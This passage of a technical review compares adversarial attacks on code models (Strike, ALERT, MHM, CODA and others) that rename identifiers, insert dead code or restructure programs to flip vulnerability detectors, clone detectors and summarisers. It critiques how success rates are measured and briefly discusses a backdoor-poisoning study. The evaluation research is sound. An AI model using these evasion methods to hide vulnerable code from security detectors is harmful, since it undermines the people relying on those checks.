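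Vulnerable C programs pose a deeper problem, because the language doesn't define what happens after an out-of-bounds write. Suppose a function declares `char name[8];` and `int is_admin = 0;`, and a long name overflows the array. Whether the overflow changes `is_admin` depends on how the compiler arranges memory. Swapping the two declarations could therefore determine whether an attacker can exploit the flaw. A sanitizer would report the same kind of error for both versions, which is enough to keep the label "vulnerable", even though the two programs can behave differently under attack.

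The uncertainty about whether Duan and colleagues used Juliet or Devign also affects the execution test. Their supposed Juliet dataset has 27,318 functions, with 2,732 in the test set, the same figures that Hort and colleagues give for Devign. But the execution test needs Juliet's source files and test inputs, which Devign's isolated functions lack, so the confirmed success rates need an explanation of where the test functions came from.

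Duan and colleagues ran no execution tests for clone detection and summarisation. They relied on static checks, vector similarity and human ratings, which they say don't establish equivalence.

### Can a language model do the checking?

A language model could in principle check edited programs that have no tests. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a benchmark for this task. It uses Python solutions to programming-contest problems and seven kinds of edit, each in a correct and a broken version. The correct loop edit, for example, turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, while the broken one makes an error such as updating the loop variable wrongly. Oza and colleagues kept a correct edit only if the program still passed all of the problem's tests, and a broken edit only if the program failed at least one.

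The pairs most relevant to adversarial attacks start as two identical programs and then receive one to five edits. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

| Model | Broken pairs rejected | Equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

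The small open models are too unreliable to use as checkers because they accept most broken programs. The OpenAI models are much better, but when nearly all the edits are valid, they can wrongly reject more valid programs than they catch broken ones. If an attack produces 1,000 programs and 15 are broken, which is about the rate in Strike's execution test, GPT-5.1 would catch about 14 of the 15 and wrongly reject 94 valid programs. GPT-5-nano would also catch about 14 but would wrongly reject only 15 valid ones.

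This calculation assumes that an attack's broken programs are as easy to recognise as the benchmark's. Some of the broken programs in CETBench are easy to recognise, particularly those in which a variable is renamed in only some places. Without that type of edit, GPT-4o rejected 75.5% of the broken pairs instead of 81.0%. Asking it to explain its reasoning first lowered the rate to 65.5%.

The benchmark's own labels depend on tests, so some of the model answers counted as mistakes may be correct. Two solutions can pass a contest's tests and still behave differently on unusual inputs that the tests don't cover. If GPT-5.1 rejects a pair because of such a difference, the benchmark counts its answer as wrong. This could be one reason it accepted only 50% to 57% of unedited pairs of different correct solutions to the same problem.

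Fine-tuning a small model on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs helps considerably. Afterward, Qwen2.5-Coder rejected 82.7% of broken pairs and accepted 96.5% of equivalent ones, similar to GPT-4o. The newest model in the comparison, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025, so a leading model of late 2026 may well do better.

SeqCoBench, a 2024 benchmark by Maveli and colleagues, is more useful as a test of similarity scores. It also contains pairs of Python programs, and each method has to rank the equivalent pairs above the others. The benchmark scores each method by average precision. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set. The best text-matching method scored 55.25%. Most language models did worse, although a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama reached 70.85%.

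CodeBERTScore, which compares programs by their vectors, scored 47.45%, barely better than random. Many attack papers cite a similar measure as evidence of quality. Duan and colleagues, for example, report average similarities of about 97%. High similarity shows that an edit is small, but the edited program may still behave differently. Changing `a + b` to `a - b` alters a single character and changes the result, while a correct rewrite of a loop alters much more of the code and preserves its behavior.

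### When the right label changes

An attack can preserve a program's behaviour and still make its original label wrong. This is least likely in clone detection, where labels are meant to describe what the programs do. If two functions do the same job, editing one without changing its behaviour leaves them clones.

Authorship is different because the label records who wrote the original program, and the evidence for it is the author's style. CodeImitator, one of the tools in Hort and colleagues' audit, can edit one source file using style information from another. If the edited file has the other author's loops and naming habits, a model can reasonably name that author, and perhaps no model could identify the real one from the code alone. The attack has disguised the author, but its success rate doesn't measure how often the model misinterprets code. Detectors of machine-written code have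 the same problem, because if a language model rewrites half of a student's program, the label "human-written" is no longer entirely true.

Summaries depend heavily on names. Take this function:

```c
double f(double price, double rate) {
    return price * rate;
}
```

Suppose a good summary of a function is "computes the tax on a price". If an attack renames the parameters to `width` and `height`, the function returns the same numbers, but "computes the area of a rectangle" is now the better summary. Duan and colleagues keep the original reference summary, so an attack can count as successful even when the model describes the new code sensibly.

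The success criterion for summaries, a BLEU-4 score of zero, adds to the problem because BLEU-4 measures only overlap with the reference's wording. Suppose the reference for `sum_positive` is "returns the sum of all positive entries" and the model outputs "adds up the values greater than zero". The two share no run of four words, so BLEU-4 is zero even though the model's summary is correct.

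## How attack success rates are calculated

One experiment can produce very different success rates, depending on which programs and wrong answers the researchers count. Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs. The victim model classifies 640 of them correctly, and the attack flips 320 of those answers. An equivalence check then confirms 288 of the flips (90%).

| What the rate divides | Result |
|---|---|
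| Flips by all programs | 320 ÷ 1,000 = 32% |
| Flips by correctly classified programs | 320 ÷ 640 = 50% |
| The same, leaving out 40 programs with nothing to rename | 320 ÷ 600 = 53.3% |
| Confirmed flips by correctly classified programs | 288 ÷ 640 = 45% |
| The same, leaving out the 32 programs that failed the check | 288 ÷ 608 = 47.4% |
| All wrong answers after the attack by all programs | 680 ÷ 1,000 = 68% |

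The last row is the victim's error rate under attack, and more than half of those errors were there before the attack began.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would prove little, even with many patients. Comparing a 50% rate from the second row with a 32% rate from the first has the same flaw. A rate that counts broken programs as successes fails the validity condition.

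### Which programs the attack has to beat

Whether a success rate is calculated over all programs or only correctly classified ones matters most when the victim model is inaccurate. Strike's 98.88% success rate against the CodeBERT vulnerability detector covers only programs the detector originally classified correctly, so its successful attacks amount to about 63% of the test set. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the CodeBERT detector was 98.70% accurate, so MHM's success rate of 57.12% would fall only to 56.4% if calculated over all programs.

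Yang and colleagues excluded programs without local variables when they tested ALERT, but an attack that inserts dead code can edit those programs. A fair comparison of the two attacks therefore needs a set of programs that both can edit. Yang, He and colleagues divide HogVul's successes by "total attempts" without defining an attempt. If every edited version counted as an attempt, an attack that fooled the victim with one in ten versions of every program would score 10%, rather than the 100% it would score if each program counted once. Tian and colleagues avoid this by counting at most one success per original program, because several successful versions probably expose the same fault.

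A combined rate can also hide which way the detector's answers changed. Duan and colleagues report the two directions separately for Strike against CodeBERT. Strike made the detector call 99.23% of 905 vulnerable functions safe and 98.50% of 837 safe functions vulnerable, a small difference.

### What counts as a success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label. For summarisation, the usual criterion is a BLEU-4 score of zero, which ignores how far the score falls. A drop from 60 to 5 therefore counts as a failed attack, while a drop from 3 to 0 counts as a success. Duan and colleagues attack only code whose summary initially scores above zero, because the rest would count as successes without any edit.

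Du and colleagues' five attacks succeeded on an average of 52.25% of programs in summarisation, 24.39% in clone detection and 22.62% in vulnerability detection. They infer that models are less robust when they generate text, but the gap may partly reflect the different success criteria. An attack on summarisation succeeds when the model's summary no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference summary, while an attack on either detection task succeeds when the model's yes-or-no answer flips.

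Some papers report the average drop in F1, which doesn't require a threshold for success but doesn't show how many programs the attack affected. The average drop is 50 points whether two programs each fall from 100 to 50 or one falls from 100 to 0 and the other doesn't change. The drops in F1 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured therefore can't be converted into success rates.

The percentage by which one attack finds more faults than another can also mislead, because it depends on how few the other attack found. On clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, CODA's rate was 27.37% and CARROT's was 3.50%, an improvement of 682%. On vulnerability prediction with CodeBERT, the rates were 89.58% and 33.72%, an improvement of only 166%, although the gain in percentage points was more than twice as large. Comparing which faults each attack finds is more informative. Tian and colleagues report that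 CODA alone succeeded on 30.68% of programs, CARROT alone on 7.48% and ALERT alone on 2.88%, so the weaker attacks found some failures that CODA missed.

### Why a weak victim inflates the rate

Strike's three main victim models for vulnerability detection classified only 63.62% to 65.23% of unedited functions correctly, in a task where guessing would score about 50%. Suppose a detector classifies some functions reliably and guesses at random on the rest. To reach 64% accuracy, it would have to classify 28% reliably and guess on 72%. Out of 1,000 functions, it would get 640 right, 360 of them by chance, and an attack that flipped only those 360 answers would have a success rate of 56% (360/640). For a detector with 98% accuracy, about 2% of the correct answers would be correct by chance.

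Real detectors don't guess at random, and Strike's success rates are too high for lucky guesses alone to explain. But rates this high make it hard to tell a strong attack from an adequate one. Newer victim models have the same problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B classified 61.86% of functions correctly, and Strike succeeded on 99.96% of those.

ALERT's success rate varies widely with the victim model and dataset. It succeeded on 53.62% of programs against a CodeBERT detector with 63.76% accuracy, but on only 4.23% against Du and colleagues' detector, which had 98.70% accuracy. Accuracy may not be the main cause of this gap, because the datasets also differ in language and difficulty. MHM succeeded on 57.12% of programs against Du and colleagues' detector, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Duan and colleagues report the same 63.76% accuracy for CodeBERT on Juliet that Yang and colleagues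 report on Devign, which adds to the doubt about Strike's dataset.

A control would help to separate the attack's contribution from the victim model's weakness. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) uses one for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen answer. The study also measures how often the trigger produces that answer in a model trained on untampered data, and its ranking excludes results that don't clearly exceed this rate. For adversarial edits, the equivalent control is the success rate of random edits with the same number of queries. Yefet and colleagues' comparison of DAMP with random names is an early example.

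### How the query limit can reverse a ranking

A final success rate measures how often an attack succeeds within one query limit. In this invented example, attack A makes a quick greedy pass and attack B runs a long genetic search.

| Query limit per program | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 8% |
| 300 | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 60% |

A paper that reports only final rates would favour B by 20 percentage points, but an attacker limited to 300 queries should choose A.

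Yang, He and colleagues found that fixing the total number of queries reversed the ranking of two attacks. In their main experiment on Devign, ALERT's average success rate was 79.6%, compared with 54.1% for DIP, the dead-code attack. With a total of 30,000 queries across all programs, however, DIP achieved about 95 successes and ALERT about 50. DIP used about 222 queries per program and ALERT 395, so DIP could attack more programs. Even at the success rates from the main experiment, DIP would have had about 73 successes and ALERT about 60.

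The success rates in that experiment are less reliable than the reversal itself. With 5,000 queries in total, ALERT's success rate was 62.85% and DIP's was 58.00%, but ALERT had attacked only 21 programs, so one more or one fewer success would change its rate by almost five points. The paper also gives 463 queries per success for DIP and 124 for HogVul, while its other figures imply about 314 and 78 at the largest budget. Limiting total queries changes how many programs an attack reaches, not how long it searches each one, so the experiment can't show how success grows with a limit per program.

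Average query counts can't replace a common query limit, because most attacks stop at the first success. Suppose an attack may use 1,000 queries per program and every success takes 100. If it succeeds on half the programs, the average is 550 queries. If it succeeds on 90% of them against an easier victim model, the average falls to 190, although the search is no more efficient. This probably explains much of why Du and colleagues' attacks averaged 366 queries for summarisation and over 1,000 for the other two tasks.

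Dividing the success rate by the average number of queries, as Yang, He and colleagues do, creates a different problem, because an attack that rarely succeeds can score well by using few queries. In Du and colleagues' study, MHM averaged a 57.83% success rate and 1,614 queries, while ACCENT, which tries names similar to the original, averaged 36.40% and 160. ACCENT's ratio is more than six times MHM's. An attack that fooled the victim on 1% of programs with a single query each would have a higher ratio than either.

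Researchers also have to decide when to stop the attacks they compare against. Yang and colleagues stopped MHM after 100 iterations because, in a trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data, over 95% of its successes came earlier. They used the same limit for clone detection and authorship, but the trial didn't cover those tasks, so it isn't evidence that 100 iterations are enough for them.

### Failed and missing validity checks

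In the opening example, the success rate is 45% if the 32 broken programs count as failures and 47.4% if they are dropped. Counting them as failures is the better choice, since the attack ran on those programs and found no valid variant. Dropping them raises an attack's success rate when it breaks programs on which it would otherwise have failed.

The confirmed rate depends on how programs that can't be checked are counted. Suppose the check can't run on 64 of the 640 programs, including 32 of the flips, and confirms 259 of the other 288 flips. The confirmed rate is 45.0% among the 576 checkable programs. Over all 640, it lies between 40.5%, if none of the unchecked flips is valid, and 45.5%, if all of them are. Strike's confirmed rates leave out the unchecked cases, so they are calculated the same way as the 45.0% here.

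When the check runs also affects the success rate. An attack that runs it during the search can reject a broken program and keep looking, while one that runs it only at the end has to count the broken program as a failure.

### Random seeds and significance tests

Most of these attacks make random choices, so their success rates vary from run to run. Tian and colleagues averaged ten runs, as did Yang, He and colleagues, while Duan and colleagues averaged three. Averaging can give a much lower rate than counting a program as a success if any run fools the victim. If each run had an independent 20% chance of fooling the victim on every program, the average would be about 20%, but at least one of ten runs would succeed on about 89% of programs.

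The number of programs tested also limits how precise a success rate is. A rate of 50% on 640 programs has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. ALERT's 35.78% rate on authorship attribution, apparently measured on 109 programs, has a margin of about nine points.

Duan and colleagues use a paired permutation test to compare Strike with each rival. The test randomly swaps the two attacks' results on individual programs many times and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. They also apply the Holm correction, because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%. Holm's method therefore requires the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. Strike's lead over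 its strongest rival remained statistically significant after this correction in all nine combinations of task and model.

This is good evidence that the differences aren't due to the random choices in the attacks or the particular programs sampled. It doesn't show how much the rates would change if someone fine-tuned the victim models again, and no significance test can correct for a weak victim model or a faulty success criterion.

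### What the companion measures miss

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Runs of the victim | Other work, such as requests to a language model |
| Running time | Time per program | Differences in hardware and implementation |
| Share of names changed | Renamed identifiers ÷ all identifiers | How often each name occurs, and all structural edits |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of the two programs' vectors | Whether they behave alike |
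| CodeBLEU | Overlap in text, syntax and data flow | How odd an inserted block looks |
| Confidence drop | Average fall in confidence in the correct label | Whether the answer changed |

An attack can need fewer queries than another and still take longer to run. Du and colleagues' combination of eight structural edits needed 446 queries per program and 14.7 minutes, while MHM needed 1,614 queries and 4.4 minutes. The structural edits were slower because transforming the code took longer than running the victim model.

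*XOXO* counts changed positions as well as changed identifiers, because one name can occur in many places. If a paper averages such measures only over successfully attacked programs, an attack that stops before succeeding on difficult programs can look more subtle than it is.

Embedding similarity differs little between the attacks in the Strike study, where every method's average for a task falls between 93.4% and 98.4%. It is hard to tell whether 97% is high without the score for two unrelated programs. CodeBLEU favours insertions because they leave the original code in place. On Devign, DIP's insertions score 0.86 to 0.88, while ALERT's renamings score 0.52 to 0.53. The attack with the larger confidence drop can also have the lower success rate. Against GraphCodeBERT on Devign, DIP lowered confidence by 0.29 and succeeded on 49.45% of programs, while HogVul lowered it by 0.26 and succeeded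 on 91.6%.

### Measuring the share of successful queries

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, propose a more general measure for methods that choose each input using earlier results, mainly software fuzzers. Let Y_t be 1 if input t triggers the event of interest, such as a bug, and 0 otherwise. The measure is the long-run share of inputs that trigger it,

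P = lim (1/T) Σ Y_t as T grows.

They estimate P from repeated runs and ask whether T was large enough for the estimate to settle.

Ranking attacks on code models by P, the share of queries that succeed, could favor an attack that works on fewer programs. Suppose two attacks each spend 50 queries on each of 100 programs. The first finds one successful variant of every program, so its P is 2% and its ASR is 100%. The second finds 40 successful variants for each of ten programs and none for the rest, so its P is 8% but its ASR is 10%.

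The paper's adversarial experiments don't settle the matter, because they add random noise to images and never use the victim model's output to choose the next change. They score each method by how close its error rate is to that of uniform random sampling, which was 14% to 18% on four image classifiers. A guided attack that caused errors 60% of the time would therefore score worse than random sampling. Xu, Liu and colleagues say they included uniform sampling for calibration and don't claim it is generally the best strategy.

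Their check on duration is more useful. Many fuzzers needed 24 hours on one benchmark program, ffmpeg, and 47 hours were not enough on another, harfbuzz. Attack papers could likewise report whether success rates were still rising, or the ranking still changing, when the search stopped.

### The minimum a paper should report

For readers to compare a success rate with another paper's, they need at least:

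- the exact dataset and victim, its accuracy on unedited programs, and the number of programs excluded for each reason;
- the success criterion, with separate results for each direction of a yes-or-no task;
- the number of flips that passed the equivalence check, failed it or couldn't be checked, and how the rate treats each group;
- success rates at several query limits per program, with the cost of any other models the attack uses;
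- the success rate of random edits at the same limits;
- the number of runs, how the paper combines them, and the uncertainty of the difference between attacks.

Publishing the result and query count for every program would let other researchers recalculate the rate with a different denominator or query limit.

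## Head-to-head comparisons of the methods

Success rates are easiest to compare when every attack runs on the same victim models and programs. In 2023, Du and colleagues ran five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, each fine-tuned for clone detection, code summarisation and vulnerability detection. The clone pairs came from BigCloneBench, the code to summarise from CodeSearchNet, and the vulnerable functions from the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite for security scanners. The experiment used 4,000 test programs per task and took over 100 million queries.

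Two of the attacks were ALERT and MHM, with MHM using random names. ACCENT tries the 30 names whose vectors are closest to that of the original name. WIR-Random ranks variables much as ALERT does, then tries up to 30 random names for each. StyleTransfer makes 500 versions of a program with random structural edits, such as converted loops, swapped statements and added log messages, and tests them on the victim model. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

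| Attack | Clones | Vulnerability | Summaries | All tasks | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 57.8% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 38.8% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 446 | 14.7 |

MHM had the highest rate on seven of the nine victims. ACCENT beat it on the other two, PLBART's clone and vulnerability detectors.

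Du and colleagues conclude that no attack is best on effectiveness, speed and quality together. MHM succeeds most often, ACCENT needs the fewest queries and WIR-Random is the fastest. ALERT stays closest to the original code on three of the four quality measures: the share of names changed, the number of characters changed and the similarity of the program vectors. ACCENT does best on the fourth, the share of tokens changed. The two attacks that use random names do worst on quality.

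They also describe a trade-off between success and queries, but the averages in the table hardly show one. ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate, and across the five attacks the correlation between success rate and queries is only about 0.1. The choice of names better explains the differences in success. ALERT and WIR-Random both work through the variables greedily in order of importance, but ALERT allows only plausible names and adds a genetic search. WIR-Random succeeded almost twice as often with a ninth of the queries, so the genetic search evidently didn't make up for the narrower choice of names.

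ALERT's quality scores may be too favorable, because they cover only the fifth of programs on which its attack succeeded, and those may have needed fewer changes. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) used a language model to rate the naturalness of adversarial programs for the same three models and tasks. It found that ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random all frequently produce unnatural code.

### Strike against four older attacks

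In 2026, Duan and colleagues compared their own attack, Strike, with ALERT, BeamAttack, ITGen and CODA on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. These are the success rates on CodeGPT.

| Attack | Clones | Vulnerability | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 32.45% | 98.82% | 66.31% |
| CODA | 18.24% | 94.95% | – |
| ITGen | 15.47% | – | – |
| ALERT | 12.49% | 62.46% | 39.91% |
| BeamAttack | 9.62% | – | 29.37% |

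In clone detection, Strike succeeded on an average of 35.50% of programs over the three models, and CODA on 24.55%. The averages for vulnerability detection were 98.54% for Strike, 93.32% for CODA and 63.10% for ALERT. For summarisation, they were 73.51% for Strike and 48.4% for ALERT.

The gaps in the table mark attacks that could not run. ITGen's public code covers only clone detection. CODA needs examples with a different label, and summaries don't have labels. BeamAttack's code requires data with the names already sorted by statement type, but doesn't include the program that sorts them. Only ALERT was therefore compared with Strike on all three tasks.

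Duan and colleagues ran the older attacks with their recommended default settings rather than a common query limit. For clone detection, CODA and ITGen used fewer queries than Strike, so they might have narrowed the gap with a longer search. The summarisation result is stronger evidence for Strike, which had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries. In vulnerability detection, Strike needed fewer queries than CODA, but both attacks succeeded so often that their success rates barely differ. The same happened on a newer victim model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, where Strike succeeded on 99.96% of programs with 806 queries and CODA on 96.18% with 1,549.

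Strike was at a disadvantage because its successes counted only if they passed the static audit. Duan and colleagues don't describe a similar requirement for the other attacks.

Twelve outside raters found CODA's programs less natural than Strike's. Duan and colleagues suggest that CODA disrupts the code by inserting blocks from programs with another label. But Tian and colleagues describe CODA as borrowing only names from those programs, and the raters in their own study found its code natural.

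### The same attack in different studies

The success rate of a single attack can vary more between studies than the success rates of different attacks vary within one study, as with ALERT against CodeBERT vulnerability detectors.

| Study | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Shi and colleagues (ALERT's developers) | 53.62% | – |
| Yang, He and colleagues (HogVul) | 78.35% | 56.02% |
| Jung and colleagues (AdvCodeGen) | 22.22% | 2.54% |

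Jung and colleagues allowed the older attacks 40 iterations with up to five substitutes per token, while ALERT normally tries 30 per variable. They took these limits from AACEGEN, an older attack that uses a model's attention weights to choose which tokens to edit. They then gave AdvCodeGen four successive edits so that it would change a similar amount of code, a median of about 38 tokens. The edits are therefore comparable in size, but the limits on the older attacks restrict those that rely on testing many names. The study's success criterion, which covers only vulnerable functions, and its filtered test set also differ from those of the other two studies.

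CODA's results vary just as much. It averaged 93.32% in vulnerability detection in the Strike study and 16.64% in the AdvCodeGen study. The other three older attacks in the AdvCodeGen study scored lower, at 16.09% for ALERT, 15.09% for AACEGEN and 11.44% for CARROT. AdvCodeGen therefore outperformed restricted versions of these attacks.

The more successful of two attacks can even differ between studies. Du and colleagues found that BeamAttack beat ALERT in all 18 of their experiments, but Duan and colleagues found that ALERT beat BeamAttack on CodeGPT for both clone detection and summarisation. The clone detection experiments used datasets of the same size from BigCloneBench and equally accurate CodeGPT models, yet ALERT's success rate was 6.59% in the first study and 12.49% in the second. Differences in settings or implementation are the most likely explanation.

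### Seven searches with the same names

Wen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running seven search algorithms on the same victim models with the same pools of names. When CodeBERT suggested the names, the algorithms had similar average success rates.

| Search | Success rate | Queries compared with greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 49.28% | 6.2 times |
| PWVS (greedy, re-ranks variables after each renaming) | 46.13% | 1.3 times |
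| Beam | 46.10% | 1.8 times |
| CodeAttack's greedy search with limits on change | 46.03% | 5.4 times |
| RNNS's ranking with greedy search | 45.76% | 1.1 times |
| Greedy | 45.14% | 1 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 7.1 times |

Six of the seven searches fall within about four percentage points. No algorithm was best on every task and model.

The study also includes a purely random search, which used random strings of letters as names and succeeded on 26.19% of programs. When the other searches used the same kind of names, greedy search succeeded on 45.68% and genetic search on 53.22%. But greedy search used 7.4 times as many queries as random search, and genetic search used 156 times as many, so some of their advantage must come from the extra attempts rather than from better guidance.

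### Names or structure?

Duan and colleagues removed parts of Strike to measure what each contributes. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| Without control-structure edits | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| Without reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
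| Without any structural edits | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| Without renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Removing renaming lowers the success rate by 27 to 48 percentage points, while removing all the structural edits lowers it by 13 to 16. On CodeBERT, removing all the structural edits together lowers it by 13.9 points, but the drops from removing each kind separately add up to 22.7. This suggests that one kind of structural edit can often replace another.

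The test compares Strike's renaming stage with its structural stages, not renaming with structural changes in general. The renaming stage can try 30 names for every remaining variable at each step, but the structural stages keep only the five rewrites of each block that are most similar to the original. A broader structural search might narrow the gap.

Wei and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their CoCoFuzzing experiments, where renaming a random variable had almost no effect on code2seq and code2vec. But they tried only one random name per program. Suppose the four variables in `sum_positive` have 30 possible names each, and three of the 120 possible renamings would fool the model. A single random renaming would succeed 2.5% of the time, so over many such programs it would barely lower the model's average score. A search that tried all 120 renamings would succeed on every program.

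Results for code2vec fit this explanation. Random renaming fooled the model 66% of the time when Yefet and colleagues allowed as many attempts as their gradient attack used. The measures also differ, because a random renaming that corrects a wrong answer raises F1 but doesn't affect a success rate.

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* compares ALERT and GPT-4 on the same victims. ALERT's renamings succeeded on an average of 72% of programs across five models, compared with 21% for names proposed by GPT-4. The study attributes ALERT's lead to its access to the models' internal representations. ALERT also tests names repeatedly on the victim, which is at least as plausible a reason.

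Renaming can also considerably reduce a model's performance without a search if it changes enough names, or the right ones. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) replaced every function name and internal variable with a random identifier. Another language model judged the quality of summaries from a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, and the score fell by 15.2% after the renaming. It fell by only 0.3% for a version of the model that also received a graph of the program's structure.

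*HEJ-Robust* (2026) tested bug-repair models using Pass@10, the share of bugs for which at least one of ten proposed repairs passes the tests. Renaming local variables lowered Pass@10 by between 50.5% and 57.31%, more than any of the seven other edits. Converting loops had a moderate effect. Renaming parameters had a smaller one, even though it used the same method for choosing new names as renaming local variables.

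Structural edits succeed more often than renaming against some victim models. Jung and colleagues applied each of AdvCodeGen's edits once, without a search. The table shows the average success rate for the six control-flow edits and for the three kinds of renaming.

| Detector | BigVul, control flow | BigVul, renaming | Devign, control flow | Devign, renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 79.6% | 51.4% | 14.8% | 19.4% |
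| CodeBERT | 69.9% | 53.6% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 17.8% | 45.0% | 9.3% | 26.5% |
| UniXcoder | 77.9% | 50.2% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| StarCoder2 | 79.2% | 48.6% | 18.6% | 32.8% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 74.9% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 12.8% |

Control-flow edits were more effective than renaming on five of the six detectors trained and tested on BigVul, while renaming was more effective on five of the six trained and tested on Devign. The models and edits were the same for both datasets, so which kind of edit works better depends heavily on the dataset. The individual rates are rough because each covers only functions that contain the relevant construct. For example, few functions contain a `goto`, and removing it succeeded on 100% of them for three BigVul detectors and 0% for three Devign detectors.

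Success rates also depend on the task. Du and colleagues found that StyleTransfer succeeded on 18.9% of programs in vulnerability detection, twice ALERT's rate, but on only 0.5% in clone detection. They suggest that clone detectors resist structural edits because their training data already contains clones with added, deleted and reordered statements.

Renaming identifiers by search is therefore the stronger single technique in most of these comparisons, but not against every victim model. Testing a model with only one kind of edit can make it look much more robust than it is.

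### Do the methods find the same weaknesses?

Running two attacks adds little if they succeed on the same programs. Wen and colleagues measured the gain from combining two searches by counting a success when either one fooled the victim model. In vulnerability detection, beam search alone succeeded on 62.2% of programs and MHM alone on 62.0%, but together they reached 81.6%. Beam search combined with genetic search reached 82.3%, while MHM combined with genetic search reached only 68.3%. MHM and genetic search, which both rely on random changes, evidently succeed on many of the same programs, while beam search succeeds on others.

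In authorship attribution, however, adding MHM to beam search raised the rate only from 52.1% to 53.0%. The larger gain in vulnerability detection may partly reflect weak victim models, which were right only 62% to 64% of the time. Combining the searches also uses the queries of both, and the study doesn't test whether a second run of the same random search would have helped as much.

To compare the attacks, Duan and colleagues split the test programs in half, used each attack on one half to produce extra training data, and retrained the victim models on that data. They then tested every retrained model on the programs from the other half with which each attack had succeeded. The table shows the accuracy of the CodeT5 clone detectors.

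| Retrained on programs from | Strike's programs | CODA's | ITGen's | BeamAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 92.24% | 90.85% | 94.20% | 89.13% |
| CODA | 84.95% | 89.79% | 85.63% | 83.71% |
| ITGen | 79.22% | 70.79% | 93.41% | 95.74% |
| BeamAttack | 82.74% | 88.71% | 97.08% | 90.30% |
| ALERT | 77.06% | 69.14% | 89.94% | 91.19% |

The detectors retrained on programs from ITGen, BeamAttack or ALERT, which only rename identifiers, correctly classified 90% to 97% of ITGen's and BeamAttack's programs, but 69% to 89% of Strike's and CODA's. This suggests that the renaming attacks expose largely the same weaknesses, and that structural edits expose additional ones. Strike makes both kinds of edit, and retraining on its programs led to correct classification of at least 89% of the programs from every attack.

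The first pattern is less clear for CodeGPT. After retraining on ITGen's programs, it classified 69.70% of ITGen's other programs correctly and 72.74% of CODA's, so it gained no special protection against renaming. Retraining on Strike's programs again worked best, and CodeGPT then classified 90% to 96% of the programs from each of the five attacks correctly.

Vulnerability detectors gained much less from retraining. Their task has only two possible answers, and their average accuracy on Strike's programs was 68.62% after retraining with Strike's programs, 55.36% with CODA's and 50.84% with ALERT's. In summarisation, the choice of attack for the training data made little difference. Models retrained on BeamAttack's programs had an average BLEU-4 of 13.56 on ALERT's programs, slightly above the 12.93 for models retrained on ALERT's own.

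These figures probably overstate the protection. The test programs presumably fooled the original model, so any retraining might correct some of them, and the study has no control model retrained only on unedited code. The test programs are also fixed, as in ALERT's retraining experiment. When Wen and colleagues attacked their retrained models again, the searches still succeeded on 37.09% of programs on average.

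### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons, with the best-performing method named first. The developers of that method ran the comparison themselves in every row except Du and colleagues' test of five attacks, Wen and colleagues' test of seven searches, and the authorship study. Rates are average ASRs unless otherwise noted. "Rules" means that the study relied mainly on its editing rules to preserve behaviour.

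| Study | Method and rivals | Task | Victims | Result | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MHM; genetic algorithm for text | Exercise recognition | LSTM | 71.3%; 10.3% | Renaming rules |
| CloneGen study | Reinforcement learning; three other strategies | Clones | TextLSTM, ASTNN, TBCCD | F1; genetic search better on TBCCD | Rules, some faulty |
| Wei and colleagues | CoCoFuzzing; random edits | Summaries, method names | NeuralCodeSum, code2seq, code2vec | BLEU or F1 lower by 2.4 to 8.4 points | Rules, some faulty |
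| Yang, Shi and colleagues | ALERT; MHM with ALERT's names | Vulnerability, clones, authorship | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 43.9%; 27.6% | Renaming rules |
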